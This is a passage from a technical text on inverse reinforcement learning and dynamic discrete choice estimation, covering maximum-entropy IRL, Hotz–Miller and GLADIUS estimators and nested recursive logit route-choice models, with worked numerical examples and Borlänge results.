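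Maximum-entropy IRL takes the observed feature totals, the transition probabilities and γ, and repeats three steps. The *backward pass* solves the soft Bellman equation from the last step to the first and gives the policy π for the current θ. The *forward pass* works out where that policy leads. If D_t(s) is the share of people in state s at step t, starting from the recorded starting states, then

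D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ D_t(s) π(a|s) p(s′|s, a), with the sum running over all s and a.

The analyst multiplies these shares by π and the features, then sums over the steps with weights γ^t to get the expected totals. The analyst then moves θ in the direction of the observed totals minus the expected ones and repeats the process with the new θ.

In the four-junction network from the previous section, with a weight of −1 on length, the forward pass starts with every traveller at junction 1. It sends 33 per cent of them to junction 2, and 27 per cent of those on to junction 3. The predicted average trip length is 2.47. If the recorded average is 2.30, the gradient is −0.17, so the weight on length should be more negative. The procedure stops at about −1.38, where the two averages are equal.

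The forward pass computes the slope of the log-likelihood by counting visits, without differentiating the value function. Otherwise, each step requires much the same work as in nested fixed point. Rawat and Rust note that, as in that method, the analyst needs a complete list of states and has to know the transition probabilities. *Guided Cost Learning*, a 2016 method, avoids the need for a complete list of states by sampling trajectories and reweighting them. It also improves the policy by only a few steps before each reward update, instead of solving for it fully.

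### Reading the future off past behaviour

The records already show how often Zurcher replaces an engine at each mileage. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used such frequencies to avoid solving the Bellman equation repeatedly. Let π̂ be the estimated choice probabilities, from simple frequencies or a smoothed version of them. When the reward is θ·x, the action value splits into two parts,

Q(s, a) = θ·R(s, a) + E(s, a),

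which solve the linear equations

R(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) π̂(a′|s′) R(s′, a′)
E(s, a) = γ Σ p(s′|s, a) π̂(a′|s′) [ −ln π̂(a′|s′) + E(s′, a′) ],

where the sums run over s′ and a′. R is the discounted total of each feature that Zurcher can expect if he takes action a now and then behaves as he has in the past. For the buses it has two entries, one for future replacements and one for future mileage costs. E is the expected benefit from future shocks. Neither depends on θ.

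The analyst therefore computes R and E once and fits an ordinary conditional logit, with R as the features and E as an extra term whose weight is fixed at 1. The log-likelihood is concave again. With K features, Rawat and Rust count K + 1 linear systems to solve in total, whereas the nested fixed point method solves the Bellman equation again for every trial θ.

However, errors in π̂ enter both R and E. Suppose the true chance of replacement in some mileage bin is 2 per cent and the data contain 20 bus-months there. Two times out of three, the analyst will see no replacements and estimate the chance as zero. The estimated benefit from shocks in that bin is then 0, when the true value is 0.10. With one replacement, the estimated chance is 5 per cent and the estimated benefit is 0.20.

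Estimating p is also difficult. Some versions of the method simulate future paths instead of solving the linear equations, and Kang points out that the error in p then builds up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which would be 10,000 months for the buses. With many continuous state variables, p becomes very hard to estimate, so the method saves computation but needs far more data.

Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 how to reduce the dependence on π̂. In their *iterated pseudo-likelihood* method, the analyst estimates θ, computes the softmax policy it implies, replaces π̂ with that policy, and estimates θ again. The method swaps the two loops of nested fixed point, so the search for θ is on the inside and each round of the outer loop updates the policy once. If the rounds converge, they give the same θ as maximising the likelihood of the choices by nested fixed point, usually with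 fewer computationally demanding steps.

One round is often nearly enough because Zurcher's policy is optimal at the true θ, so a small error in the policy barely changes the value of following it. Aguirregabiria and Mira used this property to show that, with discrete states, noise in π̂ doesn't affect the precision of the estimate of θ in large samples. The result doesn't extend to errors in p, and further rounds still help in small samples.

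The updates aren't guaranteed to converge, especially in games, where each player's best policy depends on the others' and the updates can keep overshooting. Dearing and Blevins (2025), in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, address this by updating all the players jointly and working with values instead of choice probabilities.

### Bayesian IRL

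The methods so far return one θ, but Bayesian IRL returns a collection of reward functions that could plausibly explain the behaviour. The analyst supplies a *prior*, which is a probability for each reward function before seeing the data. A random search then proposes a small change to the current reward, solves the MDP, and calculates the prior times the likelihood. If this product is higher than for the current reward, the search accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new product divided by the current one. The analyst discards the rewards from an initial period, and the rest form a sample from the *posterior*. Their spread shows how uncertain the reward is. The search may need to solve an MDP many thousands of times, once for each proposal.

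Bayesian IRL applies its softmax to ordinary action values, so the value of the next state is the maximum of the action values there instead of their log-sum. The difference matters when some actions lead to more options than others. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a road with one continuation or right onto a road with three, and all four routes have the same total reward. The maximum is the same on both sides, so Bayesian IRL predicts that half the drivers turn each way, which gives the left route 50 per cent of the traffic and each right route about 17 per cent. Under the soft Bellman equation, the right turn is worth ln 3 more than the left, so each route gets 25 per cent.

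Rawat and Rust call this *label bias*. Paths with fewer branches get a higher probability even though they are no better. If drivers follow the soft model, 75 per cent of them turn right. Bayesian IRL would fit that share by giving the right-hand road a nonexistent extra reward of ln 3, or about 1.1.

But if the three branches are nearly identical, the soft model has the red-bus problem, and the even split is the better prediction.

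### Large or unknown environments

All of these procedures need the transition probabilities and, in their basic forms, a list of states. Neither is available when a state includes a patient's medical history or the text of a novel's latest chapter. But each record also shows what happened next, and several newer methods use those observed transitions directly.

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, apply this idea to Hotz and Miller's method. They approximate R by a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state and action, φ(s, a)·ω, such as powers of mileage. For one feature x, they pick the ω that solves

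Σ φ(s, a) [ x(s, a) + γ φ(s′, a′)·ω − φ(s, a)·ω ] = 0,

where the sum runs over the recorded steps and (s′, a′) is the state and action that actually followed. The bracket is a *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the current estimate and a new one based on the next step. The equation is linear in ω, so with 20 functions the analyst solves a system of 20 equations, however many states there are. E gets the same treatment, and the conditional logit is unchanged. With discrete states and one function for each state and action, Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the result is identical to Hotz and Miller's with p and π̂ taken from frequencies.

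The other method, *approximate value iteration*, holds the latest estimate of R fixed on the right-hand side, fits a new estimate by regression, and repeats. Any machine-learning regression method can be used, so the analyst doesn't have to choose φ, but each round requires solving a new prediction problem.

Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the approximation's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with the same functions. That factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 but 10,000 at Rust's γ of 0.9999, so the guarantee is almost useless when γ is very close to 1. They recommend choosing the number of functions by comparing temporal-difference errors on data not used in the fitting.

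Kang raises a more serious objection, that temporal-difference updates can diverge. In his example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, all rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. The approximation gives the states values of ω and 2ω, so ω = 0 is exactly right. But if 99 per cent of the data come from state 1, nearly every update compares ω with a target of 1.98ω and pushes ω further from zero. The example is correct, but Kang applies it to a version that values the future as if the person always took one reference action. The equation above uses the actions people actually took, so the data match the behaviour being valued if the records cover states about as often as people visit them in the long run. Records that cover a fleet only while its engines are new would not meet that condition.

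*GLADIUS*, which Kang and co-authors published in 2025, avoids such updates and needs no estimate of π̂. It trains two neural networks, one for Q(s, a) and one, ζ(s, a), for the expected value of the next state. For each batch of records, the method

- adjusts ζ to predict the log-sum V(s′) at the state that followed, and
- adjusts Q to make the recorded choices likely and to satisfy the Bellman equation for an anchor action, whose reward the analyst has to know.

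The reward is then r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ ζ(s, a).

The second network is necessary because simply minimising the squared temporal-difference error would distort Q. For example, the bridge from the first section leads to a future worth −6 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Even if Q is exactly right, the next value differs from its average of −10.2 on every trip, and the squared error averages 41. Minimising that error would change Q to make the future look less variable than it is. GLADIUS subtracts γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))², which on average removes exactly this variance.

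According to Rawat and Rust, GLADIUS is the first method of its type with a guarantee of reaching the best solution. The guarantee assumes that the networks can represent the true functions, and Kang adds conditions on how the networks' outputs respond to their parameters. An analyst can check some of these conditions for linear models, but mostly has to assume they hold for a neural network.

*Adversarial IRL*, introduced by Justin Fu and colleagues in 2018, sets up a contest. One network controls a simulated person with policy π. Another, the *discriminator*, sees single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the real data:

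D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

The method simulates trips with the current policy, trains the discriminator to tell them from real ones, uses the discriminator's output as a reward to improve the policy, and repeats. Ideally, the discriminator ends up only guessing, so D is one half everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the real person's choice probability. The analyst keeps g as the reward and discards h, which is meant to absorb the value of future states. The split between g and h is unique only under strong assumptions or with a suitable anchor.

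Adversarial IRL doesn't need a formula for p, but it does need a simulator or the real environment to try out the policy. Kang also warns that the alternating updates may not converge. Even so, the method can handle data that the others can't. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, in which the state includes the full text of the chapters. Readers can always quit, and the study fixes the reward for quitting at zero. Its estimates imply that a platform earns more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

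### Confidence intervals for flexible models

Bootstrapping gives standard errors for the two-step and iterated methods by re-estimating everything on samples of whole buses or people drawn with replacement. For temporal-difference estimation with continuous states, Adusumilli and Eckardt correct the equation for θ so that small errors in R and E cancel out, and estimate R and E on a different part of the data from θ. Neural-network methods usually provide no standard errors. Their errors shrink slowly, and the fitting process smooths the estimates by design, which biases anything computed from them.

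van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first posted in December 2025, give valid intervals for such models. Instead of the whole reward function, they target a single number, such as how much a policy's value would change if one option disappeared. They show that ln π(a|s), which the analyst can estimate directly from choices, can stand in for the unknown reward when comparing two policies under the same transitions and γ. Any error this causes adds the same amount to the value of both policies and cancels.

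The estimator starts with the estimate computed directly from the fitted models. It then adds a weighted average of the models' prediction errors on data not used to fit them, giving more weight to states that the policy in question would visit often. This removes most of the bias. The theory requires the probability of every action in every state to be above some fixed positive minimum, and the estimate of ln π to converge faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people. One of the other fitted models can converge slowly if the model it is paired with converges quickly enough.

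In simulations with 10,000 people, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for a person who adapts to a smaller set of options. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 97.0 and 94.3 per cent of the time, respectively. With 2,500 people, coverage fell to 93.7 and 90.0 per cent, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in smaller samples.

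van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed Hotz and Miller's original application, the contraceptive choices of married couples, using 2,104 couples from American surveys. Removing sterilisation as an option would change expected births, discounted at γ = 0.95, by −0.004 per couple, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011. Most of those who would have chosen sterilisation switch to temporary contraception.

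In the same analysis, removing sterilisation raises the estimated value of the couples' behaviour by 0.385, with an interval from 0.331 to 0.440. This measure counts visible rewards and leaves out the shocks, so a ban can raise it while lowering the log-sum, as the compulsory course did in the previous section. The increase therefore doesn't show that couples would welcome a ban, and readers can't use the narrow interval to decide which of the two measures matters.

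### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on the size of the state space and on what the analyst knows about transitions.

| States | Transitions | Reward | Standard errors | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand | Known or easy to estimate | Any form with few parameters | Yes | Nested fixed point |
| Up to a few thousand | Known | Linear in features | By bootstrap | Maximum-entropy passes |
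| Too many to solve repeatedly | Easy to estimate | Linear in features | By bootstrap | Hotz–Miller, then iterate |
| Few | Known | Any, with a credible prior | Posterior spread | Bayesian IRL |
| Many or continuous | Unknown | Linear in features | Yes, with the correction | Temporal-difference estimation |
| Many or continuous | Unknown | Flexible, one action's reward known | No | GLADIUS |
| Many or continuous | Simulator available | Flexible | No | Adversarial IRL |
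| Many or continuous | Unknown | Flexible, only a policy comparison needed | Yes | The estimator of van der Laan and colleagues |

If the transitions have a simple known form, it is better to use it. Rawat and Rust report that temporal-difference estimation is then less precise than maximum likelihood, but becomes the more precise of the two as the model of transitions becomes richer. Estimating without transitions may also only delay the need for them. According to econirl's software guide *TD-CCP*, the analyst still needs them after estimation to evaluate a counterfactual.

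### Signs that an estimate has failed

Problems with nested fixed point usually arise because the inner loop stops too early. The log-likelihood then looks jagged, and θ changes when the analyst tightens the stopping rule. When γ is close to 1, the remaining Bellman error is a poor guide to the error in the values. Rawat and Rust show that if every value is too high by C, the Bellman error is (1 − γ)C, so at γ = 0.9999 an error of 100 gives a Bellman error of only 0.01. An error that is the same in every state does no harm because it leaves the policy unchanged, so it is safer to check whether the differences in value between states have settled.

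To check whether noise in the first-stage probabilities affected the estimate, the analyst can replace π̂ with the fitted policy and estimate θ again. If θ changes by much more than its standard error, the first estimate depended on the noise. Changing the width of the mileage bins is another quick test. When the iterated method itself fails, θ oscillates between rounds or converges to different values from different starting points. If it converges to different values, the analyst should compare their likelihoods before accepting any of them.

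Rarely visited states are harder to detect because the output can look normal. A neural network will produce a reward for an engine with 440,000 miles even though no bus in Zurcher's group of 37 got that far before a replacement. One warning sign is that networks trained from different random starting points give similar estimates where data are plentiful and different ones elsewhere. In the method of van der Laan and colleagues, the equivalent sign is a few records with very large weights, because computing each weight involves dividing by the estimated probability of the recorded action.

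If the discriminator in adversarial IRL does no better than chance, the policy may be imitating the real data perfectly, or the discriminator may be too weak to detect the differences. To check, the analyst can compare the simulated and real data directly, for instance by the share of trips on each road. If the simulated drivers use only two of the five routes that real drivers use, the policy reproduces only part of the behaviour, and the reward learned with it explains only that part.

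## Allowing for similar paths in sequential models

Recursive logit treats every route as a separate option, so it has the red-bus problem whenever routes overlap. Nested logit solves this problem for a short list of options, but a road network has too many routes to list and sort into nests. A sequential model can instead handle overlap one junction at a time by letting the scale of the noise differ between states.

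### The odds between two paths

Suppose each action leads to a certain next state and there is no discounting. In a plain sequential model, the probability of a path is then e^(total reward/μ) divided by a number that is the same for every path from that origin. The number cancels when we compare two paths:

P(path 1) / P(path 2) = e^((R₁ − R₂)/μ),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards. This is IIA between whole paths. The odds depend neither on the other paths available nor on how much road the two paths share. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same equations, so it has the same property.

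Take a commuter who can drive to work on a ring road or cross a bridge and then choose between two parallel streets. The ring road has two segments with a reward of −1 each. The bridge and the two streets also have a reward of −1 each, so all three paths are worth −2. With μ = 1, the value of being at the fork after the bridge is ln(e^(−1) + e^(−1)) = −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. The bridge therefore has an action value of −1.31, against −2 for the ring road, and she takes the ring road with probability

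e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−1.31)) = 1/3.

The two streets get a third each.

The two bridge paths share the unseen factors at the first junction, but the plain model adds a second, equally large set of draws at the fork. If the streets are a block apart, factors the analyst can't see give neither street much advantage over the other, so the second set should be small.

Discounting weakens IIA slightly. In present value, a shock one step later has scale γμ instead of μ, so paths that separate one step after the origin behave like a nest with λ = γ. This makes almost no difference on a half-hour drive, where γ is practically 1. When transitions are uncertain, the formula for the odds fails altogether, as Tran and colleagues point out in their 2026 review, because the commuter no longer chooses a complete path in advance.

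### A smaller scale at the fork

Now let the scale be 0.5 at the fork and 1 at the first junction. The value at the fork becomes

0.5 × ln(e^(−1/0.5) + e^(−1/0.5)) = −1 + 0.5 × ln 2 = −0.65,

so the bridge has an action value of −1.65. The ring road gets 1 / (1 + e^0.35) = 0.414 of the trips and each street gets 0.293.

These are the shares of the car and the two buses at λ = 0.5. The value at the fork, μ ln Σ e^(r/μ), is the inclusive value of a nest with μ in place of λ. If the scale at the first junction isn't 1, λ corresponds to the fork's scale divided by the first junction's scale.

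Suppose commuters behave this way and value all three paths equally, and an analyst fits a plain model with a separate constant for the ring road. As with the car and the buses, a constant of 0.35 reproduces the shares, but it comes entirely from the overlap between the other two paths. The analyst mistakenly reports that people like the ring road for its own sake. With a weight of −0.1 per minute, they seem willing to drive three and a half minutes longer to use it.

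The mistake can also affect predictions for other roads. If the ring road is the only tree-lined path and the model has a feature for trees instead of a constant, the 0.35 becomes a weight on trees, and the model will predict too much traffic on tree-lined roads elsewhere in the city.

Allowing for similar paths also matters when the network changes. If roadworks close one of the streets, the plain model makes the same error as it did when the bus company withdrew the red bus. It predicts that 59 per cent of commuters will take the ring road, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

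### Nested recursive logit

Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, extend this idea to any road network. The notation is that of recursive logit, with r(a|k) for the reward of moving from road segment k to segment a. Each segment now has its own scale, μ_k, and the traveller takes the segment with the highest r(a|k) + V(a) + μ_k ε(a). The log-sum formula gives

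V(k) = μ_k ln Σ_a e^((r(a|k) + V(a))/μ_k), with V = 0 at the destination,

and the choice probabilities are

π(a|k) = e^((r(a|k) + V(a) − V(k))/μ_k).

In recursive logit, the substitution z(k) = e^(V(k)/μ) turns the value equations into a linear system. Here the analyst can write z(k) = e^(V(k)/μ_k), but e^(V(a)/μ_k) is then z(a) raised to a power:

z(k) = Σ_a e^(r(a|k)/μ_k) z(a)^(μ_a/μ_k).

The system is linear only if all the scales are equal.

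The values also stop cancelling along a path. Suppose a route goes from segment k to segment a. The logarithm of its probability includes V(a)/μ_k, for entering a, and −V(a)/μ_a, for leaving it. These add up to V(a)(1/μ_k − 1/μ_a). Since V(a) depends on every way of continuing from a, opening or closing one of them changes the odds of the routes through a against the routes that avoid it. At the fork after the bridge, this term is −0.65 × (1 − 2) = 0.65. When one street closes, the value at the fork falls to −1 and the term rises to 1. The odds of the remaining street against the ring road therefore rise by a factor of e^0.35, from 0.71 to 1.

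Mai and colleagues solved the equations by repeated substitution, starting from the solution of the plain model, which is quick to compute. They reached high precision in about 100 rounds, compared with about 200 from an uninformed start. They also ran only about 50 rounds per trial θ early in the search and required high precision only near the maximum, which made estimation twice as fast.

The gradient of the log-likelihood is easier to compute because it requires solving only linear systems. The derivative of V(k) with respect to a preference weight is the expected total of the corresponding feature between k and the destination. The derivative with respect to a segment's scale is the entropy of the choice made at that segment times the expected number of visits to it.

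A network with thousands of segments has too many scales to estimate separately, so the analyst makes the scale a function of features:

μ_k = e^(ω·x_k).

The exponential keeps every scale positive, and ω = 0 gives back recursive logit.

A second example in the paper shows how different scales affect substitution. Six paths form two groups of three, and the paths in each group share their first road. The table gives the probabilities recomputed from the model, with a scale of 0.8 where group A's paths separate and 0.5 where group B's paths separate.

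| Path | Reward relative to A1 | All open | A1 closed | B1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 54.1% | – | 54.7% |
| A2 | −1 | 15.5% | 38.8% | 15.7% |
| A3 | −2 | 4.4% | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| B1 | −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | – |
| B2 | −1.5 | 6.4% | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| B3 | −1 | 17.3% | 33.3% | 18.3% |

When A1 closes, A2 and A3 gain 151 per cent and the B paths gain 93 per cent. When B1 closes, the other B paths gain 6 per cent and the A paths gain 1 per cent. The contrast is sharper in the second case because the smaller scale makes the B paths closer substitutes. Recursive logit would raise all five remaining paths by the same percentage each time. (The published text gives the two scales the other way round, and the published table has 0.17 for B2 after B1 closes, which should be 0.07.)

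When the overlaps form a tree like this one, the model is identical to static nested logit. It also handles networks with loops and roads that rejoin, where no such tree exists.

### The Borlänge trips

Mai and colleagues tested the model on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden. The network has 3,077 junctions and 7,459 links, and the trips contain more than 37,000 choices of the next link. There is little congestion, so treating travel times as fixed is reasonable. The reward depends on travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link. The constant penalises routes with many crossings.

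The study also tested an older correction for overlap, called *link size*. The analyst first runs a plain model with rough weights and records the share of travellers it predicts on each link. This share becomes a feature of the link. In the bridge example, the plain model predicts two thirds of commuters on the bridge and one third on every other link, so link size adds up to 1 on each bridge path and 2/3 on the ring road. A weight of −1.04 on link size reproduces the shares of 0.414 for the ring road and 0.293 for each bridge path. If one street closes, the predicted share for the ring road is the correct 50 per cent when the analyst recomputes link size, but 59 per cent with the old values.

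The scale in nested recursive logit depended on a link's travel time, its link size and the number of links leading out of it. The study tested prediction by splitting the trips at random 40 times, each time fitting the models to 80 per cent of the trips and testing them on the rest. The test error is the average of −ln P(route), so lower is better.

| Model | Log-likelihood, all trips | Average test error |
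|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −6,303.9 | 3.392 |
| Nested recursive logit | −6,187.9 | 3.336 |
| Recursive logit with link size | −6,045.6 | 3.252 |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | −5,952.0 | 3.204 |

Separate scales improve the fit with or without link size, including on held-out trips. But the gain is modest. With link size in both models, separate scales raise the probability assigned to the chosen route by about 5 per cent on average. Link size alone improves the fit of recursive logit more than twice as much as the scales do, and it adds one parameter instead of three.

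All of the test trips came from the same unchanged network, so the study tested prediction only under familiar conditions. It did not test prediction when a road opens or closes, which is when overlap matters most.

In the model with link size, the estimated scales average 0.78. They are smaller on links that carry more of the expected traffic, and about 9 per cent smaller for each additional link leading out. All the preference weights are closer to zero than in recursive logit. For instance, adding separate scales to the model without link size changes the weight on travel time from −2.49 to −1.85. Most of this change comes from measuring utility against smaller noise, so it doesn't mean that drivers care less about time than recursive logit suggested. The ratio of the left-turn weight to the time weight hardly changes.

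The scale often rises from one link to the next, which corresponds to a λ above 1. Unlike in static nested logit, this doesn't conflict with utility maximisation if the driver learns about the unseen factors only when she reaches each junction. She may well cross the bridge more often once a second street opens beyond it, because she can look at both streets before choosing. The extra bridge traffic can then put more drivers on the first street, even though every driver maximises expected utility.

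### The same equations from weighted entropy

Maximum-entropy IRL has a counterpart to separate scales. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each state's entropy term its own weight, μ(s), so that the policy maximises

E[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) − μ(s_t) ln π(a_t|s_t) ) ].

The derivation for equal weights still works when μ(s) ln π(a) replaces ln π(a). The policy becomes proportional to e^(Q(a)/μ(s)) and the value of a state becomes μ(s) ln Σ_a e^(Q(a)/μ(s)), which are the equations of nested recursive logit. The derivation also holds when transitions are random, because Q can include an average over possible next states.

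Unequal weights change two properties of the standard method. Fitting by maximum likelihood generally no longer makes the expected feature totals match the observed ones, because each step's contribution to the slope is divided by μ(s) and the terms for intermediate states no longer cancel. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but for a loss in which a prediction error in state s counts in proportion to μ(s), not for the ordinary log-likelihood that the experiments report.

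The first experiment used 1,832 driving trajectories on a network of 7,288 links. One random split put 80 per cent of them in the training set and the rest in the test set.

| | Equal weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, training trips | −2,074.3 | −1,988.8 |
| Log-likelihood, test trips | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average share of a trip matched by the most likely route | 87.6% | 89.3% |
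| Trips matched at 90 per cent or better | 63.5% | 67.1% |

The improvement is in the expected direction, but there are reasons to be cautious. The model with separate weights has extra parameters that let the scale depend on link size and on the numbers of links leading in and out. Extra parameters usually help less on new data, but this model's gain per trip is about twice as large on the test trips as on the training trips, so the split was probably lucky. The equal-weights model also had no link size in its reward, although that was the more effective correction in Borlänge.

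Nor is this likely to be independent evidence. Mai and colleagues describe the drivers as taxi drivers, but the number of trips matches the Borlänge data exactly, and 7,288 is the number of states in a later study of Borlänge. (The log-likelihoods per trip are very different from those of the 2015 study, so readers can't compare the two sets of results directly.)

In the second experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid of 25 squares in which every square except the goal had a reward of −10. Its moves went as intended 80 per cent of the time. Separate weights raised the test log-likelihood from −533.1 to −241.9. However, the demonstrations came from an optimal planner, which makes no random choices, so neither fitted model describes its behaviour. Any model that can reduce its noise will fit such data better, and the model with separate weights had a scale feature for each of the 25 squares.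 A plain model can also become nearly deterministic if all its rewards grow, so part of the gap may be due to where each search stopped.

The two models had the same most likely path and matched the test trajectories equally well, at 87.8 per cent. With separate weights, the recovered rewards were closer to uniform, as they should be, but five squares near the bottom of the grid were still wrong. The experiment shows that the method can fit this kind of data, but it is weak evidence that the method recovers rewards better in general.

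### Roads that merge

Separate scales can account for overlap between paths that start together and then divide, but not between paths that start apart and then merge. When the same commuter drives home, she can leave her workplace by the ring road or by either of the two parallel streets, which meet at the bridge. All three options have an action value of −2, so the model assigns a third of the trips to each. The scales can't change this, because the scale at the first junction affects all three options equally and the scale on each street has no effect when there is only one way to continue. The model therefore predicts that she takes the ring road on 41 per cent of morning trips and 33 per cent of evening trips, although the paths overlap by the same amount in both directions.

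*Recursive Network MEV Model for Route Choice Analysis* (Mai, 2015) deals with this by replacing the softmax at each junction with a richer model, such as cross-nested logit. If the two streets are in one nest at the workplace, with λ = 0.5, the ring road has a 41 per cent probability in the evening too.

In Mai's *recursive cross-nested logit*, every pair of onward roads at a junction has its own nest. To compute the model, the analyst adds an artificial state for each nest, so that a modelled driver moves from a road to a nest and then to the next road. Nested recursive logit on this larger network gives exactly the cross-nested model's probabilities. In Borlänge, the number of states grew from 7,288 to 31,373, and the number of rounds needed to solve for the values rose from fewer than 300 to between 300 and 700.

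The cross-nested model fit the data much better than nested recursive logit. With link size in both models, the log-likelihood rose from −5,952 to −5,675, and the test error over 20 random splits fell from 3.21 to 3.07. Even without link size, the cross-nested model reached −5,886, which is better than nested recursive logit with link size.

It is less clear that the gain comes from modelling overlap. The correlation between two onward roads could depend on their travel times, their link sizes and the number of exits from each, but the estimated effects of travel time and link size were practically zero. The estimated effect of exits was so large that nearly every pair of roads has a correlation at or near the maximum the model allows. At a junction with three onward roads, each with three exits, Mai's approximation gives a correlation of 0.498, and the maximum is 0.5. Two roads to opposite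 ends of town are therefore about as correlated in this model as two roads to the same bridge.

The estimates also show which conclusions depend on how the analyst treats similar paths. The table gives the penalties for a left turn and for an additional link, in units of travel time, for the models without link size.

| Model | Left turn | Additional link |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 0.37 | 0.165 |
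| Nested recursive logit | 0.37 | 0.139 |
| Recursive cross-nested logit | 0.38 | 0.047 |

Drivers' dislike of left turns looks like a robust finding, but their estimated dislike of additional links shrinks by about 70 per cent when the model allows for similar paths. A likely reason is that the plain model adds a bonus to the value of every junction for the number of ways to continue, and the link penalty has to offset that bonus. When similar roads add less to the value, a smaller penalty is enough.

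*Perturbed utility route choice* avoids nests. It finds the flow of travellers on every link that maximises total utility minus a convex penalty, which keeps the flow from all going onto one path. Tran and colleagues explain in their review that routes sharing a link are then automatically connected through the flow on it. Suppose the penalty is the squared flow on each link and a share q takes the ring road. The ring road's two links contribute 2q², the bridge contributes (1 − q)², and the two streets together contribute (1 − q)²/2. The total is smallest at q = 3/7, or 43 per cent. The answer is the same for the morning and evening trips because the calculation doesn't include the direction of travel.

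Different combinations of complete routes can produce the same link flows, so the method is better suited to predicting traffic than to learning about an individual's preferences.

### Beyond road networks

Economists have brought correlated shocks into dynamic models of other decisions. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller showed in 2011 that Hotz and Miller's shortcut, which reads future values off past choice frequencies, also works with generalized extreme value shocks. With independent shocks and μ = 1, the gap between the value of a state and the value of one action, V(s) − Q(s, a), is −ln π(a|s). If the shocks have a nested logit structure, the gap becomes

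V(s) − Q(s, a) = −λ ln π(a|s) − (1 − λ) ln π(nest of a|s).

For the blue bus at λ = 0.5, the gap is −0.5 ln 0.293 − 0.5 ln 0.586 = 0.88. The car is alone in its nest, so its gap is −ln 0.414, which is also 0.88, as expected for options of equal value. An analyst can therefore group similar actions, such as several kinds of contraception, and still avoid solving the Bellman equation again for every trial θ.

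A sequential model can also describe a choice with no natural sequence. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (Tran and Mai, 2023) studies people who pick several items at once, such as books from a library. There are about 848 million ways to pick 10 books out of 40, too many to list, so the paper represents each selection as a path through a network. The reader considers the books one by one, taking or leaving each, and the state records the current book and the number taken so far. The network needs fewer than a thousand states, and recursive logit on it is identical to a conditional logit over all possible selections.

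Selections can overlap, as routes do. For example, two sets of ten books may have nine in common. Tran and Mai use nested recursive logit to allow for this, and report that it fits real data better than recursive logit and also predicts better. However, the order of the books is arbitrary, and when the scales are unequal, changing the order can change the predictions.

### When the values don't exist

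Without discounting, the value equations may have no solution. Suppose every junction offers three onward roads, each with a reward of −1, and the scale μ is 1. Each additional step triples the number of possible routes and multiplies the weight of each route by e^(−1), or 0.37. The combined weight grows by a factor of 1.10 per step, so the sum over all routes is infinite. If μ is 0.5, the factor is 3 × e^(−2) = 0.41 and the sum is finite.

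A search for θ can thus reach a region where the likelihood doesn't exist. Mai and colleagues (2015) note that weights of large enough magnitude avoid this, so they are a sensible starting point. The problem remains if people enjoy some feature of a road, such as a view, because a loop past it can then have a positive reward. A result from Mai and Jaillet for a wider class of models implies that a unique solution always exists when γ is below 1 and the set of states is finite, even if every state has its own entropy weight.

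Another solution is to rule out very long routes. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) adds to the state how much of a resource, such as time or battery charge, the traveller has used so far, and gives zero probability to any route that exceeds a limit. If every step uses some of the resource, the traveller can never return to the same state, so the equations always have exactly one solution. In simulations on the Sioux Falls road network with positive weights on some features, the plain model failed every time and the constrained model worked.

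Limiting which routes are permitted doesn't correct for overlap between them, because the constrained model is a conditional logit over the permitted routes and IIA still holds between them. In one of the paper's examples, a deadline of two and a half hours eliminates two of four routes. The shares of the other two rise from 61 and 22 per cent to 73 and 27 per cent, and the odds between them stay at 2.7 to 1. The paper also describes a version with separate scales for each state.

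For the Borlänge trips, Tran and colleagues set the limit at 106 links, the length of the longest recorded trip. The constrained model had a higher log-likelihood on held-out trips in all 30 random splits, with the average improving from −3.43 to −3.38, but it took about 50 times as much computing. The improvement is less impressive because the constrained model was almost certain to do better. The limit came from the full data set, including the held-out trips, so it removed only routes that nobody took, and for any given θ, removing those routes raises the probability of all the others.

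### Telling scales from overlap features

Three explanations fit the commuter's shares of 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293 perfectly: a scale of 0.5 at the fork, a weight of −1.04 on link size, and a real preference of 0.35 for the ring road. Data on trips between many origins and destinations help to separate them, because overlap varies from trip to trip while the preference for a given road should stay the same.

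Mai and colleagues (2015) warn that the scales and the link-size weight draw on the same variation in the data, although they found no identification problem in Borlänge. Still, adding separate scales shrinks the weight on link size from −0.227 to −0.155, and adding link size to the reward shrinks its coefficient in the scale from −0.674 to −0.581. An analyst who wants to interpret either number should report it with and without the other term.

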